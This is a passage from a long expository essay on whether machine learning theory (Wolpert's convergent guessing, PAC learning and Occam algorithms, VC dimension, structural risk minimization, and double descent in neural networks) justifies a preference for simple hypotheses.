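The reply does not support the claim that every capable AI must prefer simplicity. If anything, it counts against that claim, because it replaces one universal preference with many local ones, and a user may choose a hypothesis class for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that their account fits deep learning less well. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so most of the bias comes from the training procedure and little from the hypothesis class.

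### Does successful learning imply the razor?

Several years before the no-free-lunch theorems, Wolpert (1990) thought that Occam's razor might be impossible to prove from first principles. In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, he set out to show instead that anyone who believes a learner's guesses improve with more data must also accept the razor.

He calls this improvement convergent guessing. It applies to a system with many possible settings, such as a neural network with adjustable weights, where each setting determines an answer to every question. Convergent guessing holds for a target if a setting picked at random from those that fit the training data has an expected error on unseen questions that approaches zero as the training set grows.

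Wolpert defines Occam's razor as the claim that the simpler of two explanations for the data gives better guesses on unseen questions, on average. To test it, he compares the average error of the simplest settings that fit the data with that of the most complex ones. The razor applies if the simplest settings have the lower error.

The argument then depends on how Wolpert measures simplicity. He rejects program length and the number of parameters, because an engineer can change either without changing any guesses, for instance by packing several parameters into one long number. He derives his measure from the guesses instead. On this measure, the simplest settings are those that give the most common answer among all the settings that fit, so using the razor means choosing that answer. The most complex settings are spread evenly over all possible answers.

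With two possible answers, the proof is short:

1. The most complex settings are split evenly between the two answers, so they are wrong half the time.
2. The most popular answer to a question is wrong only if at least half of the fitting settings get that question wrong.
3. Let E be the expected error of a randomly picked fitting setting. The most popular answer can then be wrong on at most a fraction 2E of questions, because a larger fraction would push the average error above E.
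4. If E is below one quarter, 2E is below one half, so the simplest settings do better than the most complex ones.
5. Convergent guessing guarantees that E eventually falls below one quarter.

Wolpert extends the theorem to any finite number of possible answers. For answers on a continuous scale, he also has to assume, roughly, that the most popular guess and the average guess are equally accurate.

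The theorem is correct, but its razor is weak. It shows that the most popular answer beats blind guessing, which is an even spread over all answers, but not that it beats a randomly picked setting that fits the data. Suppose practically every fitting setting gets the same eight of ten questions right, and 51% get each of the other two wrong. A random fitting setting is then wrong about 10% of the time, while the most popular answer is wrong 20% of the time. Wolpert gives a similar example and concludes that convergent guessing alone can't exclude such cases.

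Wolpert's premise, convergent guessing, is also stronger than his conclusion, the razor. Convergent guessing requires the error to shrink towards zero, whereas the razor applies whenever the most popular answer does better than blind guessing. A system whose most popular answer stayed right 60% of the time indefinitely would satisfy the razor without converging. Wolpert can derive convergent guessing from the razor only by adding further conditions.

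We could accept a strong premise if we had independent grounds for it, but logic doesn't supply them. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a randomly chosen setting that fits the data has an error of one half on unseen cases, averaged equally over all targets, so guesses can't converge on the right answer for every target. Watching a system improve so far doesn't prove that it will keep improving, because, as Hume argued, past patterns don't logically guarantee future ones.

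Even if we grant the premise, Wolpert's result wouldn't favour Copy. If most of the system settings that fit the data compute Flip, Flip is the simplest hypothesis by his measure. He expects ordinary measures such as program length to roughly agree with his, but admits this is extremely hard to check.

### Simplicity as a posit

Someone unconvinced by all these arguments can still keep the razor without justifying it. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposed in 2025 that we accept simplicity as a fundamental posit that cannot be justified. This avoids Hume's circle, because we no longer defend simplicity by citing its past success. It also requires no more than other learners need, since a learner that guesses Flip relies on an equally unproven assumption.

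An agent can start from a different posit without making a logical mistake, so the proposal can't show that every capable AI must use the razor. People who adopt the posit still have to agree on a reference language.

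## Occam algorithms: when the ability to learn implies the ability to compress

A learner can have a provable guarantee without assuming anything about simplicity, provided that the true rule belongs to a hypothesis class fixed in advance. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard guarantee, PAC learning, in 1984. In 1987, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved in *Occam's Razor* that any efficient learner that finds compact enough hypotheses is a PAC learner. Later results show that finding compact hypotheses is also necessary for PAC learning, in a limited sense. These results are probably the closest that learning theory has come to proving that a learner must use Occam's razor.

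### What PAC learning guarantees

In PAC learning, an unknown target rule from the hypothesis class labels every input 0 or 1. The learner receives m labeled examples, whose inputs come independently from a single unknown probability distribution. A hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution.

The user picks two small numbers, the largest acceptable error ε and the acceptable risk δ that an unrepresentative sample makes the learner fail. A class is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough examples, outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs. The learning is efficient if the number of examples and the computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the length of an input and the size of the target (the length of its shortest description).

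For a finite class H, any method that outputs a fitting hypothesis will do. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani give the proof in a chapter of their 1994 textbook, also called *Occam's Razor*:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad hypothesis gets all m of them right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
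3. At most |H| hypotheses are bad, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. The probability that at least one bad hypothesis fits all the data is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose the class has 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Then ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so 724 examples are enough. With 95% probability, every hypothesis that fits them all will be right on at least 90% of new cases.

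| Hypotheses in the class | Examples that suffice (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 41 |
| 2¹⁰ | 100 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 724 |
| 2²⁰⁰ | 1,417 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 6,962 |

Doubling the size of the class requires only about seven more examples, but some classes are still too big. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 binary inputs, one for each way to fill in a truth table with 1,048,576 rows. For the class of all these functions, the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, or seven for every row. After seeing that many, the learner has little left to predict, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

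### Compact hypotheses are enough

If a class has 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, each can have its own 100-bit name. A learner that finds a hypothesis fitting 724 examples has compressed 724 labels into 100 bits, because anyone who has the inputs and the name can work out the labels.

An Occam algorithm does this for samples of every size. In Kearns and Vazirani's definition, it runs in polynomial time and outputs a hypothesis that fits all m examples and is at most (ns)^β × m^α bits long. Here n is the length of an input, s is the size of the target, and α and β are constants. The essential condition is that α is less than 1, so that the hypothesis grows more slowly than the data.

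Blumer's theorem follows by putting this length into the counting formula. Suppose an algorithm's hypotheses never exceed 100√m bits, so there are about 2^(100√m) of them. For ε = 0.1, the formula then requires 0.1m to be at least 69.3√m + 3.0. Because m grows faster than √m, this holds once there are about 480,000 examples. At that point the hypothesis can be 69,000 bits long, or 14% of the number of labels. In any large problem, the proof guarantees an error of at most 10% only if the hypothesis is no more than about 14% as long as the list of labels.

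Finding the shortest hypothesis that fits the data is NP-hard for some classes, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Blumer and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement, so an Occam algorithm doesn't have to find the shortest one.

Kearns and Vazirani describe an Occam algorithm, due to Haussler, for rules that require several conditions at once. Suppose a bank records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each customer, and the true rule is that three particular conditions must all hold. A simpler learner starts with all 2,000 possible conditions (each fact and its opposite) and deletes every condition that some positive example violates. The remaining conditions fit the data but may include hundreds that are unnecessary. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ rules of this type, so the guarantee requires about 11,000 examples.

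Haussler's algorithm then shortens the result. From the remaining conditions, it repeatedly picks the one that rules out the most negative examples not yet ruled out, until none are left. With 1,800 examples, it never picks more than 23 conditions. That is far more than the minimum of three, but it limits the number of possible outputs enough that 1,800 examples suffice. This advantage depends on the true rule being short. If the rule had 900 conditions, the algorithm's guarantee would be no better than the simple learner's.

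Sometimes an efficient learner does better with longer hypotheses. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Oxford physicists Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis discuss the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C each require several conditions to hold at once. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. But any such rule can be expanded into a long list of short clauses, each of the form "at least one of these three conditions holds", and finding a list that fits is easy. With 20 variables, the compact form allows at most 27²⁰ rules, so 690 examples suffice. The clause form allows about 2^9,920, which raises the number of examples to roughly 69,000. A machine with plenty of data but little time should use the longer form.

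### Turning a learner into a compressor

An Occam algorithm is sufficient for learning a class, but a class might also be learnable for some reason other than compactness. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt gave a partial answer in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (conference version 1990, journal version 1992). They proved that for many natural classes, if an efficient PAC learner exists, then so does an Occam algorithm.

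Their proof builds the Occam algorithm out of the learner. A PAC learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, so it has to work when the sample is the whole world:

1. Take the m examples and give each a probability of 1/m. Whenever the learner asks for an example, pick one of these at random.
2. Run the learner with its acceptable error set to ε = m^(−1/(k+1)). The constant k describes how quickly the learner's output gets longer as ε shrinks: its length grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵏ at most.
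3. The learner's guarantee now applies to the sample itself. With high probability, its hypothesis is wrong on at most εm of the m examples.
4. Compare the hypothesis with the sample and list its mistakes.
5. Output the hypothesis together with the list, as "follow this rule, except on these inputs, where the answer is the opposite".

The final output fits every example. To be compact, it needs both a short rule and a short list of exceptions, but a smaller ε means fewer exceptions and a longer rule. The value of ε in step 2 balances the two, so that each grows in proportion to m^(k/(k+1)), which is slower than m.

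For k = 1 and m = 10,000, the learner runs with ε = 0.01 and leaves at most 100 exceptions. If each input is 40 bits long, listing 100 exceptions takes 4,000 bits, while the labels take 10,000 bits. The next table shows how the list grows.

| Examples | Acceptable error | Most exceptions | Bits to list them | Compared with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 400 | 400% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 4,000 | 40% |
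| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 0.4% |

The construction works only if adding exceptions to a rule in the class always gives another rule in the class. Board and Pitt call a class closed under exception lists if it has this property and an efficient program can add the exceptions. Decision trees, Boolean formulas, finite automata and arbitrary computer programs form closed classes. The three copying rules from the truth table do not, because adding one exception to Copy gives Off and adding two gives Flip, and neither of those copies an input.

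The closure condition matters only if the algorithm must choose its hypothesis from the class being learned. In their chapter, Kearns and Vazirani leave the converse as an exercise for every efficiently learnable class. They can omit the closure condition because their definition lets the hypotheses come from a different class than the target.

### A repair to the theorem

Board and Pitt's Occam algorithm differs slightly from the kind Blumer and colleagues had defined. It takes the target's size s and the acceptable risk δ as inputs, and the limit on the complexity of its hypotheses may rise as δ gets smaller. Blumer's algorithms receive only the sample, and their limit doesn't depend on δ. Later researchers used the converse as though these differences didn't matter. In the preprint *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023, revised September 2025), Keinath-Esmail sets out to justify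 that use.

The repair replaces both missing inputs with a single number, y. The algorithm runs the learner as if the target had size y and the acceptable risk were 1/y. It makes y about as large as the sample allows, by choosing it so that the learner's time limit is at most m steps for y but more than m for 2y. If the sample is big enough, y is at least s and 1/y is at most δ, so the learner's guarantee covers the actual problem. The proof then follows Board and Pitt's, except that it measures the complexity of the algorithm's possible outputs by their VC dimension instead of their length. The dimension grows as m^α, where α = (k² + 2k)/(k + 1)², which is 3/4 for k = 1.

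One step of this proof looks incomplete. The limit on the VC dimension also contains a power of y, which Keinath-Esmail treats as a power of s, arguing that y and s are polynomially related. But the sample size determines y, so y grows with more data even if the target stays the same. When k = 1, the limit can then grow as fast as m^(3/2), which is too fast to guarantee any compression.

The gap is probably fixable, because an algorithm that has the sample can test the learner's hypothesis on it. The algorithm could start with y = 1 and double y until the hypothesis makes few enough mistakes, which would normally happen soon after y passes s.

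### What kind of necessity this is

Board and Pitt interpret their result as showing that, for many classes, PAC learnability is equivalent to data compression. If a machine can learn such a class efficiently, some algorithm can learn it by compressing, but other successful learners of the same class need not compress.

For example, suppose a learner finds a good rule from 10,000 examples with 40-bit inputs, then adds a million exceptions, chosen at random from the inputs it hasn't seen. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so on average the exceptions raise its error by only about one in a million, whatever the distribution of examples, and it still predicts almost perfectly. But listing the exceptions takes 40 million bits, and no encoding could get a typical hypothesis of this kind below 20 million. The hypothesis is thousands of times longer than the 10,000 labels it was learned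 from.

Keinath-Esmail does have a result that covers every efficient PAC learner, though its proof relies on the same step about y and s. It describes each such learner as an "approximate" Occam algorithm, which may get a small fraction of the sample wrong. This doesn't conflict with the example, because the result compares the hypothesis with a much larger sample than the learner needs. A program's running time limits the length of the hypothesis it can output. If the padded learner gets 10,000 examples from a collection of 100 million, its 40-million-bit hypothesis reproduces nearly all of the 100 million labels, which counts as compression.

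In this sense, any efficient learner that generalizes also compresses, but the compression is a by-product of predicting well. The learner doesn't have to compare the lengths of hypotheses or favour shorter ones, and the padded learner favours longer ones. If one of the three flipping rules is true, a learner restricted to them also compresses, because it replaces any number of labels with a choice among three.

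The compression in Board and Pitt's construction can also be very weak. If k is 3 instead of 1, 10,000 examples may leave 1,000 exceptions, which take 40,000 bits to list. The list is shorter than the labels only with more than 2.56 million examples. For k = 10, the exponent in Keinath-Esmail's version is 120/121, so the output's complexity grows almost as fast as the data.

Kearns and Vazirani note that Robert Schapire's work on boosting gives a much stronger converse. Boosting combines many hypotheses, each only somewhat better than chance, into an accurate one, and the length of the combination grows very slowly as its error falls. An algorithm can therefore aim for an error below 1/m on a sample of m examples, which means it makes no mistakes on the sample and has none to list. This removes most of the earlier converse's weakness, but the result still shows only that a compressing algorithm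 exists.

### Few hypotheses or simple ones?

Even the original theorem may have less to do with simplicity than its name suggests. Blumer and colleagues presented it as support for Occam's razor, but the proof depends on the number of hypotheses, not their simplicity. If we replace the 2¹⁰⁰ shortest hypotheses with any other 2¹⁰⁰ that include the target, 724 examples still suffice.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, turned this into an objection by proving a very similar theorem for an Anti-Occam algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. Anyone who thinks Blumer's theorem justifies Occam's razor would also have to accept that Herrmann's justifies an Anti-Occam's razor.

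The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point before Blumer's theorem. In 1978 he derived a link between simplicity and credibility, but Sterkenburg quotes him as immediately adding that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Pearl would have got identical results from any other set of hypotheses of the same size. A class of hypotheses with short descriptions has to be small because there are few short descriptions.

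The reverse doesn't hold, and Shalizi gives an example of a small class made up almost entirely of very long rules. He numbers all classification rules, shortest first, and keeps only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of data points. The first four numbers are 16, 3²⁷, 5³¹²⁵ and 7⁸²³⁵⁴³. The fourth rule is about 2.3 million bits long, and the fifth about a trillion. With 10,000 data points, the class has 1,229 rules, one for each prime up to 10,000. If one of them fits all the data, its error is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

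This example is slightly weaker than it looks, because a defender of the razor could say that Shalizi's rules are simple after all. The fifth rule takes a trillion bits to write out, but "rule number 11^(11^11)" identifies it in a few characters, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. We could avoid this objection by choosing 1,229 rules at random, before seeing any data, from those that are a million bits long. Almost none of them would have a description much shorter than a million bits, and the guarantee would be the same.

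The defender might answer that anyone who has the list of chosen rules can identify each one in 11 bits, but that again means choosing the code to suit the hypotheses.

### Does the target belong to the class?

Keinath-Esmail and Louis, replying to Herrmann, focus on the condition that the target belongs to the class. An arbitrary set of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses probably won't contain it. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 binary inputs, so a random set of 2¹⁰⁰ would leave out practically all of them, and the guarantee would be useless. Someone has to know something about the target already to choose a small set that contains it.

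An Occam algorithm meets the proviso automatically, because its length limit is never lower than the target's length. The simplest case, ignoring search time, is a learner that tries hypotheses from shortest to longest and outputs the first one that fits. The target itself fits, so if it is the Nth hypothesis on the list, the learner can only output one of the first N, and (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. This works without knowing N in advance.

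An Anti-Occam algorithm can't use this method, because there may be no longest hypothesis to start from. If the language allows redundant descriptions, every function has infinitely many. Herrmann's algorithm could keep only the shortest description of each function, but finding those is NP-hard for some classes. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that his algorithm is not well posed. Shalizi sympathizes with much of their reply but thinks this conclusion is unfair. He says Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined but depend on the choice of representation, and points out that Occam algorithms do too.

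Suppose we grant Herrmann a finite list and let his algorithm keep every function whose shortest description exceeds some length, so that it doesn't miss a complex target. Keinath-Esmail and Louis show that this class is too big to learn efficiently. With 20 binary inputs, it contains nearly all possible functions, and by the formula his algorithm needs about 7.3 million examples. The shortest-first learner needs about 730 if the target has a 100-bit description.

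That comparison depends on the target having a short description. Almost all functions are incompressible, so for a typical target the shortest-first learner would need millions of examples too. But the number it needs grows with the length of the target's description, whereas the Anti-Occam learner always needs millions.

So the reply succeeds against Herrmann's particular algorithm, but it doesn't restore the argument for the razor, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't claim that it does. They agree with him that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they dismiss the remarks about the razor in Blumer's paper as "decorative prose". They also think Board and Pitt's converse doesn't change this, since it doesn't show that an Occam algorithm has any advantage over other PAC learners for the same class.

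They defend simplicity only as a convenient way to organize a search, and accept that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could in principle replace it. The shortest-first learner works because its list has a beginning. A learner whose list put the flipping rules ahead of the copying rules, or mixed million-bit rules in with short ones, would also reach the target eventually and have the same kind of guarantee.

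The order of the list affects how many examples the guarantee requires. It requires 724 for a target at position 2^100 and 69,345 for one at position 2^10,000. Keinath-Esmail and Louis recommend trying short hypotheses first when little is known about the problem. This is good advice if the rules we want to learn tend to have short descriptions in the language we use, but we can't establish that by counting hypotheses.

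## Simple hypothesis classes, and neural networks that succeed without them

Counting hypotheses only works for finite classes, and most learning systems choose from infinitely many hypotheses. There are infinitely many straight lines, for example, so the formula with ln|H| would require infinitely many examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 by counting the different ways a class can label the data. They showed that a class has a learning guarantee that holds for every distribution of examples if and only if its capacity is finite.

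### Counting labelings

Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate the theory with mangoes. Suppose a learner uses a mango's softness, on a scale from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), to predict whether it is good. A threshold rule labels a mango good if its softness is above some number, and an interval rule labels it good if its softness is between two numbers. The table shows which labelings each class of rules can produce for three mangoes, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

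| Softness 0.2 | Softness 0.5 | Softness 0.8 | Some threshold rule does this | Some interval rule does this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way. The class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules shatter any single mango but no pair, because they can't label the harder one good and the softer one bad, so their VC dimension is 1. Interval rules shatter pairs but can't produce the labels in the last row of the table, so their VC dimension is 2. If color is a second feature, each mango is a point in a square, and rules that divide the square with a straight line have a VC dimension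 of 3.

There are infinitely many interval rules, but on 100 mangoes of different softness they produce only 5,051 labelings, out of about 10³⁰ possible. In general, a class with VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most mᵈ + 1 ways, while the number of possible labelings doubles with every new input. With some extra work, the counting argument for finite classes then works if we count labelings instead of hypotheses.

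### One parameter, infinite capacity

Threshold rules have one adjustable parameter and interval rules have two, which matches their VC dimensions. The sine curves sin(αx) break the pattern.

The single parameter α gives the curves sin(αx) an infinite VC dimension. For example, a rule that outputs 1 where the curve is positive and 0 elsewhere gives 1 for the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 when α = π. Adding 10π to α changes only the first output to 0, adding 100π changes only the second, and adding 1,000π changes only the third, so combining these additions can produce any pattern of outputs.

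| Labels wanted | α | αx for the three inputs | Signs of the sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | π | 0.1π, 0.01π, 0.001π | +, +, + |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101π | 10.1π, 1.01π, 0.101π | +, −, + |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1,011π | 101.1π, 10.11π, 1.011π | −, +, − |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1,111π | 111.1π, 11.11π, 1.111π | −, −, − |

The same method works for any number of inputs, because α can have as many digits as there are labels to store. The number of parameters doesn't measure how much information each one holds.

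Sterkenburg thinks it reasonable to call a class complex if it can fit almost anything, but he accepts that intuitions about the sine family conflict. Someone who considers the family simple could object that VC dimension is a poor measure of simplicity. But VC dimension has the advantage of not changing when someone rewrites the hypotheses in another language. It can change if someone redescribes the inputs, for instance by treating every two observations as one, but that also changes the number of examples.

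### What finite capacity guarantees

By the law of large numbers, the training error of a hypothesis picked in advance converges to its true error (the error on new examples) as examples accumulate. But a learner picks its hypothesis after looking at the data, and in a rich enough class some hypothesis will fit the data by luck.

A class has the uniform convergence property if enough data makes this kind of luck improbable. For any ε and δ, there must be a sample size at which, for every distribution, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that *every* hypothesis in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory is that a class has this property if and only if its VC dimension, d, is finite. A finite VC dimension is also necessary and sufficient for some learner to guarantee an error within ε of the best in the class. The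 number of examples needed is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data, and when d is large, multiplying it by ten takes about ten times as much.

The capacity has to be finite because of the no-free-lunch theorem. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number m of training examples, the class shatters some set of 2m inputs, meaning it contains a perfect hypothesis for every labeling of them. A learner that sees at most half of these inputs has an expected error of at least one quarter on some labeling, however large m is.

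No algorithm can guarantee learning for every distribution if the hypothesis class has infinite capacity, so this is a real "must". But the requirement applies to the class, not to each rule in it, so a small class of million-bit rules meets it. The theorem also assumes that all examples, in training and afterwards, come independently from one unchanging source, which Hume would not have granted.

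### A case for simplicity without a simple world

Sterkenburg turns the theorem into an argument with two premises:

1. To have these guarantees, one must keep the hypothesis class simple.
2. One should aim to have them.

It follows that one should aim to keep the class simple. Neither premise assumes that the truth is simple.

Even someone who expects a complicated truth has a reason to use a simple class, because if the truth lies far outside the class, the training error will be high. Suppose the boundary between good and bad mangoes is a spiral, and the learner can only draw straight lines. It will do badly, but uniform convergence keeps training error close to true error, so its training error will also be high, perhaps 40%. The user can then see that the class is wrong and change it. A learner that can draw any polynomial curve can reach a training error of zero whether or not it has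 found the boundary.

However, the guarantee is about samples nobody has drawn yet, so concluding that a particular hypothesis is good because it has a low training error requires a further argument, for example that otherwise something very improbable must have happened.

The second premise is the weaker one. Anyone who cared only about the guarantees would choose a class with a single hypothesis, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. A simpler class lowers the risk of overfitting, where the learner mistakes noise for a pattern, but raises the risk that even the best hypothesis in the class is poor. How simple the class should be depends on what the user already knows about mangoes, and Sterkenburg says the theory can't determine the right choice.

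### Trading fit against capacity

Vapnik's method of structural risk minimization uses the data to make part of this decision. The user lists hypothesis classes in order, each of finite VC dimension, and gives each a weight so that the weights sum to at most one. The learner then picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is √((d − ln w − ln δ)/m), where d and w are the VC dimension and weight of the first class on the list that contains the hypothesis.

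The next table shows this calculation for polynomial curves that separate good mangoes from bad ones, with 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the constant set to 1. The training errors are invented.

| Degree of curve | VC dimension | Weight | Best training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 15% | 8.2% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 8% | 10.2% | **18.2%** |
| 3 | 10 | 1/8 | 7% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
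| 10 | 66 | 1/1,024 | 0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

The learner picks a quadratic curve, even though a degree-10 curve fits every example. With 100,000 examples, the penalties would be a tenth as large. If a degree-10 curve still made no mistakes, the learner would pick it because its sum, 2.8%, would be the lowest. That choice would be justified, since such a good fit could hardly be luck.

Preferring the simpler class can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the list has only straight lines and quadratic curves, with equal weights. With the same 1,000 examples, a learner that picks the best-fitting quadratic without any penalty has an error term of 9.5 points in its guarantee. For structural risk minimization, the error term is 8.2 points if the learner chooses a straight line and 9.8 points if it chooses a quadratic, and which it chooses depends on the unknown distribution. (Sterkenburg, who makes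 this comparison, uses VC dimensions of 4 and 5, but the standard values are 3 and 6.)

Sterkenburg also accepts that the theory can't justify one list over another, however natural it feels to divide polynomials by degree.

He does prove that some kind of penalty is unavoidable here. Structural risk minimization has a weaker guarantee than PAC learning, because the number of examples needed may depend on how far down the list of classes the best hypothesis is. A learner that always minimizes its training error on a class of infinite VC dimension can't have even this weaker guarantee, so to get it, the learner must sometimes accept a worse fit. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no list of classes of finite VC dimension includes every function, so the user still has to leave some out.

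### Networks that fit random labels

To get guarantees, a learner must therefore restrict its hypothesis class or trade fit for simplicity. Large neural networks appear to do neither. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on two versions of a standard image collection, one with the original training labels and one with random ones.

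Nothing about an image predicts a random label, so with ten equally common labels, as in the CIFAR-10 collection of 60,000 small images, every learner gets about 90% of new cases wrong. Yet the networks fitted the random training labels almost perfectly, so their true error was nearly 90 percentage points higher than their training error. When trained on the original labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones.

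These networks had far more adjustable weights than there were training images. Their fit to random labels is evidence that their capacity is high in practice, even if training reaches only a small part of what they could represent. Uniform convergence holds for every distribution, including one with random labels, so if the reachable functions formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would have been small there too. No network can predict random labels on new images, so the networks would have had to fail on the training images as well. For yes-or-no labels, a class that produces at least half of all labelings of m inputs has a VC dimension d of about m/2 or more, so d is never small compared with the number of examples.

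Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of explicit regularization: data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (disabling random parts of the network during training). Accuracy on new images fell slightly but stayed very good. With one or more of these methods on, most of the networks still fitted random labels extremely well. So explicit regularization did not determine whether the networks memorized or generalized.

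### Why noise puts a floor under the gap

The classical guarantees can't cover a learner that interpolates noisy data. Suppose a fraction q of labels are wrong at random, with q below one half for yes-or-no labels. The best possible hypothesis has a true error of q. A learner that interpolates has a training error of zero, so the gap between its training error and its true error equals its true error, which is at least q. No valid bound on the gap can therefore be smaller than q.

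If 10% of the labels are noise, a network with a true error of 11% is close to the best possible. But if it fits its training data perfectly, the gap between its training error and its true error is 11 points, and that gap stays above 10 points even with a billion examples. For a class of finite capacity, the gap would have to shrink towards zero as the number of examples grew.

Sterkenburg and colleagues overstate slightly when they call bounds on such a gap vacuous, because a proof that the gap is at most 12 points would be useful when guessing is wrong half the time. The calculation rules out a guarantee that improves without limit as data accumulate. If the labels contain no noise, it rules out nothing, and the case against simple classes depends on the random-label experiment alone. Neither the calculation nor the experiment rules out guarantees that depend on the trained network itself,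 for instance on the size of its weights.

### Double descent

The classical theory led statisticians to expect true error to follow a U-shaped curve as the capacity of a class grows. Error first falls, because the class contains better hypotheses, and then rises, because the learner overfits. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to much larger classes, using neural networks, decision trees and combinations of many models. True error rose as the classes approached the interpolation threshold, the point at which they could just fit all the training data. Beyond the threshold it fell again, sometimes below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent.

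Other researchers later found versions of it in literature from decades earlier. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, for several of the methods, the curve becomes U-shaped again if one measures capacity by an effective number of parameters. They did not examine deep learning.

None of this contradicts the fundamental theorem. A learner needs finite capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every distribution, including one that labels photographs by coin flips. These networks only have to recognize real photographs, and they succeed at that without the guarantee. They are counterexamples to the claim that a learner must have a simple hypothesis class to succeed.

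### The simplest perfect fit

A defender of Occam's razor can argue that even when the hypothesis class is not simple, training may favor simple functions among those that fit the data perfectly.

For linear models, this is partly a theorem. Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ that both start at zero. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and an output of 2, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input. Because the inputs are equal, the weights stay equal, and training stops when both are 1. This pair has the smallest norm, the usual measure of the weights' overall size, of any pair that fits. The squares of its weights sum to 2, compared with 4 for the weights 2 and 0, and 34 for 5 and −3. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent starting from zero also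 finds the smallest-norm fit in any linear model with at least as many features as examples.

Belkin generalizes this into the principle of choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, which he calls "a very pure form of Occam's razor". The principle would also explain the second descent. If a larger class contains a smaller one, its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth as the smaller class's, and may be smoother.

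Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin describe how interpolation can be harmless in such cases. In the linear models they analyze, the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise in the training data and has almost no effect on predictions elsewhere.

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues that benign interpolation needs only a flexible hypothesis class, a training objective that requires a good fit, and a preference for simpler functions among those that fit. He describes this preference in neural networks as a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. Whether networks have it is an empirical question.

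### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation leaves out a step. In the classical theory, a proof connects the simplicity of a class to the gap between training and true error. The newer accounts define simplicity as a property of a single function, such as a small norm or a short program, and assume that functions with this property predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that they do, and they think the familiar name "Occam's razor" makes the assumption look better supported than it is.

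In the small linear model, suppose someone records the second input in millimeters instead of centimeters. The training example now has inputs of 1 and 10, and the smallest weights that fit are about 0.02 and 0.2. For a new case in which the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the original model predicts 1 and the new one predicts 0.02. Both models fit the data perfectly, and each has the smallest norm of any that fit in its own units. Whether small weights predict well therefore depends on the units, and the choice of units is part of the inductive bias.

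There is a theorem that connects single hypotheses to generalization, which qualifies the claim that none does. If we choose a prefix-free code before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with a codeword of L bits has a true error at most √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)) above its training error, where m is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 8 percentage points for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits. For one of 100,000 bits it is 83 points, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

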